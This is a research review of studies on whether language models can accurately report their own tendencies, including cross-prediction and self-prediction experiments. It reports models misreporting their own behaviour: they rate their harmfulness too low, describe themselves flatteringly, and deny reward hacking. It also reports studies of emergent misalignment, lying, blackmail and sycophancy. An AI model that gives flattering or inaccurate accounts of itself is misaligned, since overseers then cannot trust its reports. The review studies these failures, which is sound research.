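Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, put the same questions to a model at three stages. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models rated their own harmfulness near zero. The averages after each round of training were:

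| Training data | Harmful behaviour | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models' self-ratings couldn't rise and fall like this if they were repeating a fixed answer about AI assistants. But the models trained to answer trivia questions wrongly may call themselves harmful because that is the wrong answer for an AI assistant. The code models are better evidence because their training didn't include false answers to questions, although their self-ratings rose less.

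After retraining, the trivia models' self-ratings fell much further than their harmful behaviour did, so someone relying on the ratings would have thought the models were nearly back to normal.

### Do risky choices bring risky words with them?

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, provide evidence that making a model gamble doesn't always make it talk about risk too. If it always did, Betley and colleagues' result would be less interesting. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues pushed the internal activations of four open models in chosen directions, without any fine-tuning, and measured how the models played two gambling games and answered two personality questionnaires.

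Directions derived from a model's own choices changed how it played in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, but their typical effect on the questionnaires was no larger than a random direction might produce. Directions derived from descriptions of personality, including descriptions of risk-takers, shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases but did not change how the model played in any case.

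So a push towards gambling doesn't automatically make a model describe itself as a gambler. This isn't a direct test of the fine-tuning result, because training can change a model's choices and its self-description at once. The directions derived from choices were also narrow, keeping only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched from one game to the other. Training on a variety of risky choices might teach something more general.

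### Random preference weights

Even with all these controls, a model could guess "risk-seeking" because it is one of only a few obvious answers. Plunkett and colleagues made the answer much harder to guess. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random between −100 and +100. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were trained on 50 choices per character and were never given the weights.

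To illustrate the scoring with an invented example, suppose Macbeth's intended weights are the first column of numbers below. Each condo is scored from 0 to 1 on five attributes. Condo A, which is large, tall, dim and noisy, scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Condo B scores 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives −75 for A and 61 for B, so the training answer is B.

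| Attribute | Intended weight | Estimated from choices | Model's report | Common-sense guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | −50 | −20 | 80 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | −100 | −60 | 50 |
| Natural light | 30 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Quietness | 90 | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Walkability | 10 | 40 | −10 | 60 |

The model may not have learned the intended weights exactly, so the researchers estimate the ones it actually uses from its choices between new pairs of condos. They fit a logistic regression:

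P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅))

Here *d* is the difference between A and B on an attribute, as a share of that attribute's range, and β is the weight to be estimated. Suppose two condos differ only in ceiling height, A is taller by half the range, and the model picks A 10% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, so the weight on height is −2.2/0.5 = −4.4. Real pairs differ on all five attributes, so the regression finds the five weights that best fit many choices. Rescaling the weights so that the largest in magnitude is 100 or −100 makes them easier to read.

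In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute and tell it not to give its decision, so the prompt contains no earlier choices from which it could work out the weights. In the example, the estimated weights correlate with the intended weights at 0.97, so the model learned Macbeth's preferences well. The model's reported weights correlate with the estimated weights at 0.87, while the common-sense guess correlates with them at only 0.06.

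One character proves little, because two unrelated sets of five numbers will have a correlation of 0.5 or more about one time in five. Plunkett and colleagues compared all 500 weights:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Trained model's reports and the weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and the weights the trained model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |

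The last row matters because training might not have fully replaced the model's common-sense preferences. If the model still slightly favoured high ceilings, a report based on common sense would be partly right. The original models' reports show that this overlap could account for very little of the accuracy.

The design excludes a leading question, since nothing in the prompt indicates whether Macbeth likes high ceilings. It also excludes a stock description, because one answer can't fit 100 sets of random weights. A general boost to certain words wouldn't help much either, since the model has to give the sign and relative size of each weight for the right character. (That also makes these odd self-reports, because the model describes how it chooses while playing somebody else.)

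The weights had to be random because, with ordinary preferences, the same common sense can guide both a model's choices and its account of them. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence that the model knows how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues saw this when they also tested the trained models on 100 characters absent from training, where both the choices and the reports relied on the models' existing ideas about each character. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40, nearly as high as for the learned preferences.

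After the researchers trained the models to state the intended weights for half the characters, the models' reports for the other half improved, reaching correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 with the weights they used.

The random weights don't show whether the model is monitoring its decisions or retrieving a stored fact about itself, though either way the report comes from its training. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the second possibility causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, a model relying on a stored fact could still call itself risk-seeking after losing that preference. The risky-choice experiment doesn't rule out causal bypassing either.

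### Accurate reports can arrive late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment using 100 characters and open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They measured decision performance as the correlation between the weights estimated from a model's choices and the intended weights, and faithfulness as the correlation between those estimates and the weights the model reported.

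Before preference training, every model above 0.6 billion parameters scored above chance on faithfulness, and larger models scored higher. The models hadn't learned any of the random preferences yet, so these scores reflect their priors. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense shaped both the models' choices and their reports.

Training soon removed this agreement. All the models reached a decision performance of around 0.9, but in the comparison of sizes only the largest began to recover even its original, moderate faithfulness. The 32-billion-parameter model did much better after the researchers adjusted its training settings:

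| Training checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model must have become much better at reporting what it had learned, although its training never included a report. Better choices can't explain most of the rise in faithfulness. If the reports had stayed equally close to the intended weights, faithfulness would have risen only in proportion to decision performance, to about 0.28. The wording of the questions can't explain the rise either, because it was the same at both checkpoints.

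A test at checkpoint 1,000 would therefore have suggested that the model could hardly describe its preferences. Good behaviour also doesn't guarantee accurate reports later. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative faithfulness, so their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices. A model that relied only on common sense should have scored about zero, because the intended weights were random. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain the negative scores.

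What a model can report may also depend on where it stores the preferences. The 14-billion-parameter model reported poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suspect that the machinery for describing a preference can use it only if it is stored early enough. (They also compared which added weights mattered for choosing and for reporting, and found more overlap in models with accurate reports.)

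The delay may not be general. In Gemma 4 models, faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low. Qwen's reports didn't show the early collapse when written reasoning was switched on, though that was a single run. The researchers also chose the settings for their main model from 15 random combinations, partly by how faithful its reports were. This selection couldn't produce a correlation of 0.83 across 100 characters by luck, but it means we shouldn't expect the same correlation from a typical training run.

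### A constraint followed but not reported

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) seems to have found the opposite effect. He trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from 900 recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, such as butter with olive oil. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for leaving them out. The training prompts never mentioned a ban.

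Training on recipes and reinforcement learning each raised the share of answers that avoided all five banned ingredients from 4% to about 90% on 100 new dishes. To test whether the model would report this behaviour explicitly, Agarwal asked it to list the ingredients it would use, then any others that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. The original model named an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients, compared with 0.16 after training on recipes and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

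The original model had no ban to report, so its 0.48 can't reflect self-knowledge. It presumably named garlic or butter sometimes because they are common ingredients. A drop below that level therefore doesn't show that the model lost knowledge of its own rules.

A simpler explanation for the drop is that the model could score only by writing the words it had been trained not to write. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the share of answers with at least one banned ingredient fell from 93% to 36% after training on recipes, and to 14% after reinforcement learning. Agarwal concludes that the model had learned to avoid the words even when describing somebody else's cooking.

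A third version shows the problem with the scoring. Agarwal tried to reward the model for avoiding the ingredients in its own recipes and including them in a chef's. The model ended up using them almost everywhere, with only 3% compliance, yet it got the highest reporting score of all, 0.76. The score is meant to measure how well a model knows its constraint, so it shouldn't favour a model that ignores that constraint.

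Another question stated that the model had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones. The original model, which had received no such training, named at least one of the five in 65% of its answers. This is the clearest case here of a question's wording prompting the answer. Without this baseline, a 65% rate from the fine-tuned model would have looked like good evidence of self-awareness.

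Agarwal argues that the model could still access the constraint, because its answers about what it would personally use predicted which ingredients would appear in its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. But listing ingredients is close to the trained task itself, so a model could answer correctly just by continuing the trained pattern. The result also seems to conflict with the others, since the model that produced it avoided garlic only 19% of the time and so can't have omitted all five ingredients from 90% of dishes.

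He tested one objection, that the model had never seen an example of describing itself. Adding 20 examples that named all five ingredients left the reporting score at 0.16. But these were only about 2% of the data, and the other examples still taught the model not to use the words.

The study covers one model, five ingredients and one wording per type of question, and it used a program to search for the ingredients' names. The model's size matters too, since Atkinson and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model also learned its task without being able to report it. The result is good evidence that compliance doesn't guarantee a usable report, but it provides little evidence about larger models or constraints other than avoiding particular words. A fairer test would let the model pick the banned ingredients by letter from a list.

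### Turning the description back into an instruction

When there are no intended weights to compare with a model's report, researchers can give the model its own description as an instruction and check whether the behaviour returns. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, call this plug-in evaluation. They added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only the word's internal representation, using examples in which a request containing the word was followed by, say, a single-sentence answer. They then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word with the model's description.

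They scored each description by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

share closed = (usual − with description) / (usual − training examples)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the new word, and asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences, 65% of the way to the training average. No person would have guessed this effect from the word "lack", so judging descriptions only by whether they look right would miss some that work.

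Across seven kinds of behaviour, the new words themselves closed 92% of the gap on average. Long descriptions closed 83%, and the first synonym the model offered closed 25%.

This check can expose an empty or invented description, because such a description won't reproduce the behaviour. The check is weaker evidence about where a description came from. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and the synonyms Gemma gave for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. These synonyms look like leftovers from the starting point, but asking for an "accurate" answer still closed 27% of the gap. A description can therefore partly pass the check without reflecting anything the model learned.

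The long descriptions have a different problem, because another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions. If those answers were unusually short, Gemini could have recommended short answers for that reason, even if Gemma had never described itself that way. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with a word that made Gemma overuse "like". It would help to add two controls, testing each description on the behaviours it wasn't meant for and giving Gemini only the content of the answers, not their style.

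Researchers could apply the same check to Macbeth's condo choices by giving the reported weights to the original model and counting how often its choices matched those of the trained one. A failure would be harder to interpret for a broad description such as "risk-seeking", because the description could be correct but too vague to determine another model's choices. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used prompts instead of changing activations. Descriptions of personality affected models' statements about risk more than their play.

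## Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

Plunkett and colleagues' random preference weights rule out a lucky guess, but a second model trained on Macbeth's choices between condos could presumably learn to report the same weights. Its report would still be out-of-context inference, but some researchers make the stronger claim that models have privileged access, meaning they can use information about themselves that an outside observer with the same inputs cannot. Testing this claim means comparing a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's.

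### Training two models on the same behaviour

In the best-known comparison, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their response to a certain prompt would be, then ran the prompt separately to find the true answer. They asked about a property of the response because a model could reproduce the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical framing and answering the prompt.

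In cross-prediction, two models train on the first model's behaviour and then both predict it. With Llama 3.1 70B as the first model and GPT-4o as the outsider, the steps were:

1. Record Llama's responses to many prompts, and fine-tune Llama on about 30,000 questions about them.
2. Record the responses again, because fine-tuning changes Llama's behaviour slightly, and fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about the new responses.
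3. Ask both models to predict the fine-tuned Llama's responses on tasks that neither saw in training.

The training tasks included finishing sentences from Wikipedia and continuing lists of countries. The test tasks included continuing lists of animals and answering exam questions. Neither model could write out any reasoning. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that Llama tried to predict GPT-4o:

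| Model being predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. If general ability decided the result, GPT-4o should have won both comparisons, because it is the more capable model. The scores look low partly because some questions have many possible answers. Before training, GPT-4o scored 32.6%, close to the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. The advantage was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, the oldest model.

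Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training data to test whether GPT-4o needed more examples of Llama's behaviour. Its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, a little higher than in the main comparison but still far below Llama's 48.5%. More examples of the same kind would therefore not have closed the gap, though a model more like Llama might have learned more from them.

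The self-trained models also predicted how likely different answers were, although their training answers came only from their most likely response to each prompt, with no indication of how likely it was. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should give "a" a 70% chance of being the second letter. On questions like this, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 points after training on its own behaviour. Cross-prediction training reduced the error only to 21.3 points. Llama had no clear advantage of this kind on some other properties, such as whether its answer would be one of a given set of options.

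In another experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions included. On new prompts where GPT-4o's response had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on stored facts about its earlier responses, it should have kept predicting the old ones. Fine-tuning can also make a model more predictable, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a sample adjusted to remove the difference in predictability, and the predictions still matched the new behaviour more often.

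They argue that another model trained on the same data would probably not change in the same way. This is plausible, but they could have tested it by also giving Claude's responses to a cross-trained model.

The advantage had limits. When the researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models had learned a good deal about Llama's sycophancy, its tendency to give in to users, but Llama had no advantage. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer on questions about long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review. The training also transferred poorly. On a broad test of self-knowledge, models clearly improved only on a task much like the training,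 and they didn't get clearly better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may predict themselves by self-simulation. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out in its earlier layers that it would write "Fuji", then use its later layers to find the "u". This is a two-hop question in which the model's own response is the bridge.

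The researchers did not look inside the models for this simulation, but it would explain much of what they found. A model can work out its next word in one forward pass, but a film review takes hundreds, so the review would be harder to simulate. The simulation would also use the model's current weights, so its predictions would change when its behaviour did. The sycophancy result fits less neatly, though simulating both the model's first answer and its reaction to being challenged may be too much for a single pass.

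Self-simulation would give a model privileged access without stored information about its own behavior. Llama would not need to have learned that it tends to output "Fuji", because it could compute its response to the current prompt. GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, since running the prompt through its own layers produces GPT-4o's response.

This is why some researchers accept the result without calling it introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* treats privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and argues that this doesn't show explicit awareness of how it processes information.

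### How similar and how well informed is the outsider?

A model might predict its own behaviour best simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection to cross-prediction in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Llama and GPT-4o trained on the same examples, but they differ in many other ways.

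Their own experiment used 21 open models, some of them near twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. It compared two measures of a model's preference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The direct measure came from the probabilities that the model gave the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers measured a model's stated preference by asking it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and recording how strongly it favoured each answer. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

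Across 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough for the comparison to be informative, a model's stated preferences did not correlate significantly more with its own direct preferences than with those of a nearly identical model. The correlation was on average only 0.03 lower for unrelated models, and it never exceeded 0.25 for any pairing, including a model with itself. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result even when the text was a string of random words.

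The researchers also used a regression to look for an advantage beyond what similarity would predict. They found none, but this test can miss a real advantage. Suppose a model's stated preferences are a noisy readout of its own probabilities and correlate with them at 0.2. If another model's probabilities correlate with the first model's at 0.5, the stated preferences should correlate with the other model's probabilities at about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Similarity alone predicts both correlations, so the regression would find no extra advantage, even though the stated preferences came from the model's own probabilities. The small drop for unrelated models is better evidence against privileged access, although correlations this low could not drop much.

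The study also doesn't directly contradict the cross-prediction result, because it didn't train the models to predict themselves. Binder and colleagues also found that models had little ability to do this before training. An obvious next step would be to repeat cross-prediction with a nearly identical model as the outsider. But a tie would be hard to interpret, because if models predict themselves by simulating themselves, the outsider could get most answers right by simulating itself.

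Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a more general standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Under this standard, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

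They were responding to Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, who had counted it as introspection when a model correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly text is picked from the model's probabilities. But any reader, not just the model, could infer a high temperature from an odd sentence the model had just written.

To test this, the researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or one with no style specified. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Each model then said whether its temperature was high or low. The requested style affected the answers much more than the actual temperature, which the researchers varied from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one.

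They then gave all four models sentences written at clearly low or high temperatures, along with a description of what the writer had been asked for. The writers judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and neither beat random guessing. This is a good demonstration of the standard but a weak test of introspection in general, because the software applies the temperature after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model may have no internal trace of it to report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) has since built a stricter definition of privileged access on the same standard.

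The limit on computation matters too, because anyone who can send Llama a prompt can read the second letter of its response directly, which takes little computation and is more reliable than asking Llama to predict it. Song and colleagues cite the cross-prediction result as evidence of privileged access, but it may not count as introspection on a strict reading of their definition.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

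Later experiments have used questions closer to what people would want a model to explain, such as whether changing the prompt would have changed its answer. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short program's output in 26 of 30 responses when the program's inputs were named "max" and "min". It made the error in only one of 30 responses when the inputs were renamed "a" and "b".

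They trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions, even on prompts from a new source, but a model trained to predict the other model's behaviour did so as well as the other model itself.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reached a similar result with a wider range of questions. In one example, a misleading sentence added to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted that their answer would stay the same. The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three families of open models. When they compared predictions across models, they found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself.

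The best evidence that models do have an advantage comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which measured how much models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict it. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some models might have gained from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning. The objection about similarity applies here too, because a close relative of the model might have explained its behaviour equally well.

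### Asking about AI agents in general

A useful comparison doesn't always need a second model. *Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, compares models' answers about themselves with their answers about AI agents in general, as well as with several other sources of predictions.

The nine evaluations include tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure, reward hacking (here, picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points) and blackmail in invented office scenarios. The twelve model entries come from six companies. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appear twice, once with written reasoning and once without.

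In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The researchers then ask for a prediction of each rate and correlate the predicted and measured rates across the subjects set aside for the final test.

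Correlation measures whether predictions follow the right pattern, even if the numbers are too low. If a model gives in on 60% of law questions and 20% of biology questions, predictions of 30% and 10% still rank the two subjects correctly. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. Because its self-report didn't vary between subjects, the correlation was undefined and was scored as zero. When Llama saw the exact questions and predicted its behaviour on each, the correlation was 0.20. Averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking Llama anything, gave a correlation of 0.37.

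Averaged over all the models and evaluations, the correlations were:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact items and asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact items and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the exact items and asked about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
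| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

The score of 0.35 slightly exaggerates the outsiders' advantage, because averaging many models' answers removes some of the noise in each. In a fairer comparison, which pairs one model's answers with one model's behaviour, the correlation was 0.27 when both came from the same model and 0.25 when they came from different models. We would expect a gap this small if the models were mostly describing a typical AI assistant.

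The score of 0.53 shows how much of the behaviour depends on the situation rather than on the individual model. Self-prediction does not have to beat it, because the score uses real measurements of how models behave.

Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a record of their own measured behaviour in other situations. This raised the correlation from 0.04 with a description alone to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. When the models read each other's records, they predicted the others about as well as they predicted themselves.

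### How much was there to know?

A low correlation could also come from noisy measurements. With 20 questions, a true rate of 30% will typically come out about 10 points too high or too low, so even perfect predictions wouldn't match the measured rates exactly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, and dropped any combination of model and evaluation whose ceiling was below about 0.71. In the typical remaining case, self-prediction with the exact items reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains little of the failure.

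Another possibility is that the models behave so similarly that there is nothing individual to know. The researchers estimated the model-specific share of behaviour from the correlation *r* between a model's rates and the other models' average, and the noise ceiling *c*:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

For example, if *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the other models account for (0.6 / 0.9)² = 44% of the variation that isn't noise, which leaves 56% unexplained. The unexplained share was only about 4% for accuracy on academic questions, because models tend to score low on the same subjects. Even perfect self-prediction would add almost nothing to a generic answer in that case. The unexplained share reached about 97% in a test where the model plays an airline's customer service agent and users press it to break company policy.

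The airline test is therefore much better suited to detecting self-knowledge. Questions about the model itself gave a correlation of 0.11, compared with −0.09 for questions about AI agents in general. On a related measure, how often the agent hands the customer over to a human, the scores were 0.22 and 0.02. These differences may not reflect self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21 on the same two measures. Each correlation is also based on only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of what could be a long conversation.

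The exact items helped models predict a little that could not be predicted from the other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Some of that could come from reading the questions carefully, which requires no self-knowledge.

Larger models weren't detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were better by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

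### A favourable bias

Models flattered themselves when estimating harmful behaviour. When questions only described the test items, their estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When questions included the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On academic questions, where a high score is flattering, their estimates from a description were 7 points higher for themselves. So the models were not just giving lower numbers whenever a question mentioned them.

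The wording of the question may explain part of this. When asked how often it would lie, a model can answer with a rule, such as "I would not", while a question about AI assistants calls for an estimate of how often they lie. In an experiment that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about a typical assistant.

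Describing the behaviour in more detail could make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate of its own reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% when the question included an explanation that this meant choosing wrong answers for points. The added detail should have made the estimate more accurate, but it also made the behaviour sound worse.

### When training changes the behaviour

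Training a model to report its own tendencies may change those tendencies. Suppose a model answers yes to 80% of a certain kind of question, and researchers train it to output "80" when asked for this rate. If the training also lowers the rate to 60%, the report is now wrong. Training the model again to output "60" may change the rate once more.

Training a model on records of its behaviour can change that behaviour. To measure this effect, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions about their attitudes and behaviour, then measured the behaviour again. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour but only 0.85 with its new behaviour, so someone who tested it against the training records would have overestimated its self-knowledge. Gemma 4 31B's behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions fit its old and new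 behaviour about equally well.

The result for Llama 3.3 70B is harder to explain. Its behaviour changed the most, and the researchers write that its predictions partly describe its old behaviour. But they report that those predictions correlate at 0.93 with its new behaviour and 0.74 with its old, which suggests that the predictions mostly kept up with the change.

Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. After training, Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but predictions of Gemma from the average behaviour of other models also improved by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 could reflect self-knowledge. When the researchers gave Llama the kind of training used in cross-prediction, subtracting the outside improvement in this way removed essentially all of its gain.

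Binder and colleagues avoided the worst of the problem by training the outsider on Llama's behaviour after Llama's own training, which if anything favoured the outsider. Zeng and colleagues mostly measured behaviour once, before training, because they assumed their small LoRA adapters would change it little. They tested that assumption in a separate run by measuring the behaviour again at intervals.

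### Single prompts and general tendencies

These negative results don't refute the cross-prediction experiment, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Binder and colleagues asked what a model would say next in response to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how often it would do something across many situations. Similarly, a person can easily tell you the next word they were going to say but may have little idea how often they interrupt.

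Blandfort and Pawar tested both abilities in the same models. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 questions of the cross-prediction type, then tested them on single prompts and on their general tendencies:

| Model | Accuracy on single prompts, before and after | Correlation of self-reported rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
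| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have scored between 38% and 43% on the single prompts, so all four models clearly learned that task, but their descriptions of their general tendencies barely improved. This part of the study shows that models can learn to predict single responses, but it included no second model trained on the same responses, so it can't show that they predict themselves better than an outsider could.

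The researchers offer a tentative explanation. When a model reads a prompt, the forward pass already contains information about its next word, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to report a property of that word. No single pass contains how often the model gives in on law questions. To find that rate, the model would have to simulate many conversations and average the results, or have a stored summary. Fine-tuning can add a summary, but apparently only for the kinds of question it covers.

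In another experiment that fits this account, they showed models the exact academic questions and asked how well a different, named model would do. The predictions correlated more with the predicting model's own accuracy (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the process of answering it, and the result then influences the prediction, whichever model that prediction is about. This resembles self-simulation, but these correlations come from data used to develop the methods, and a related advantage for self-prediction on these questions nearly disappeared in the final test.

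The explanation doesn't fully account for the results with the exact items. Models made a separate prediction for each item, which should have given self-simulation a chance to help, but they had almost no advantage over outsiders. Training on single prompts didn't consistently improve these predictions either. Part of the reason may be that many of the items, including the sycophancy questions, involved more than one response. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o on sycophancy questions in the original cross-prediction experiment. Blandfort and Pawar propose having a model write out its response to an item before predicting the outcome, which would show whether it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.

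## Can a report on internal states be worked out from the prompt alone?

Some self-report tests ask about a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, rather than its behaviour. The researcher calculates the right answer from the activations, so it may seem that only a model with access to them could give it. But once training has fixed the weights, the activations depend entirely on the text. If *x* is the text, *h*(*x*) the activations and *g* the researcher's rule for turning them into a label, then:

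label = g(h(x))

The label is therefore also a function of the text. That function may be too complicated for anyone to work out without running the model, or as simple as whether the sentence is long.

### Labels that follow the meaning of the text

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used short sentences describing everyday actions, some of them clearly wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the wrong actions from a model's activations, and sorted the sentences into two groups by the probe's score. The model then saw some sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. It did well, so the researchers concluded that it could monitor its own activations.

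*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, offers a simpler explanation: the probe's labels mostly match whether a sentence describes wrongdoing, which the model can infer from the text. The paper tests this by randomly reassigning the "right" and "wrong" labels before training a new probe. That probe still picked out a direction in the activations, so a model with access to its own activations could in principle have predicted the new probe's labels perfectly. But the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, and the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

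This removes the original evidence for monitoring, but it doesn't show that models can't monitor anything. A model may never use a randomly chosen direction, so it could fail even if it has access to many of its internal states.

Ji-An and colleagues also made labels from principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Nobody chose what these directions mean, so it is less obvious how the text could reveal the labels. Singh and colleagues tested this with an input-only predictor, a classifier that uses only the input embeddings, which are the fixed vectors a model looks up for each piece of text before its first layer. They averaged the embeddings over each sentence, which removed information about word order. With the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better.

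A second claim by Ji-An and colleagues, that models can control their activations, has a similar weakness. They asked a model to write a sentence that would get a particular label, which it could do just by writing something kind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* instead had four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its activations but was not told what the score measured.

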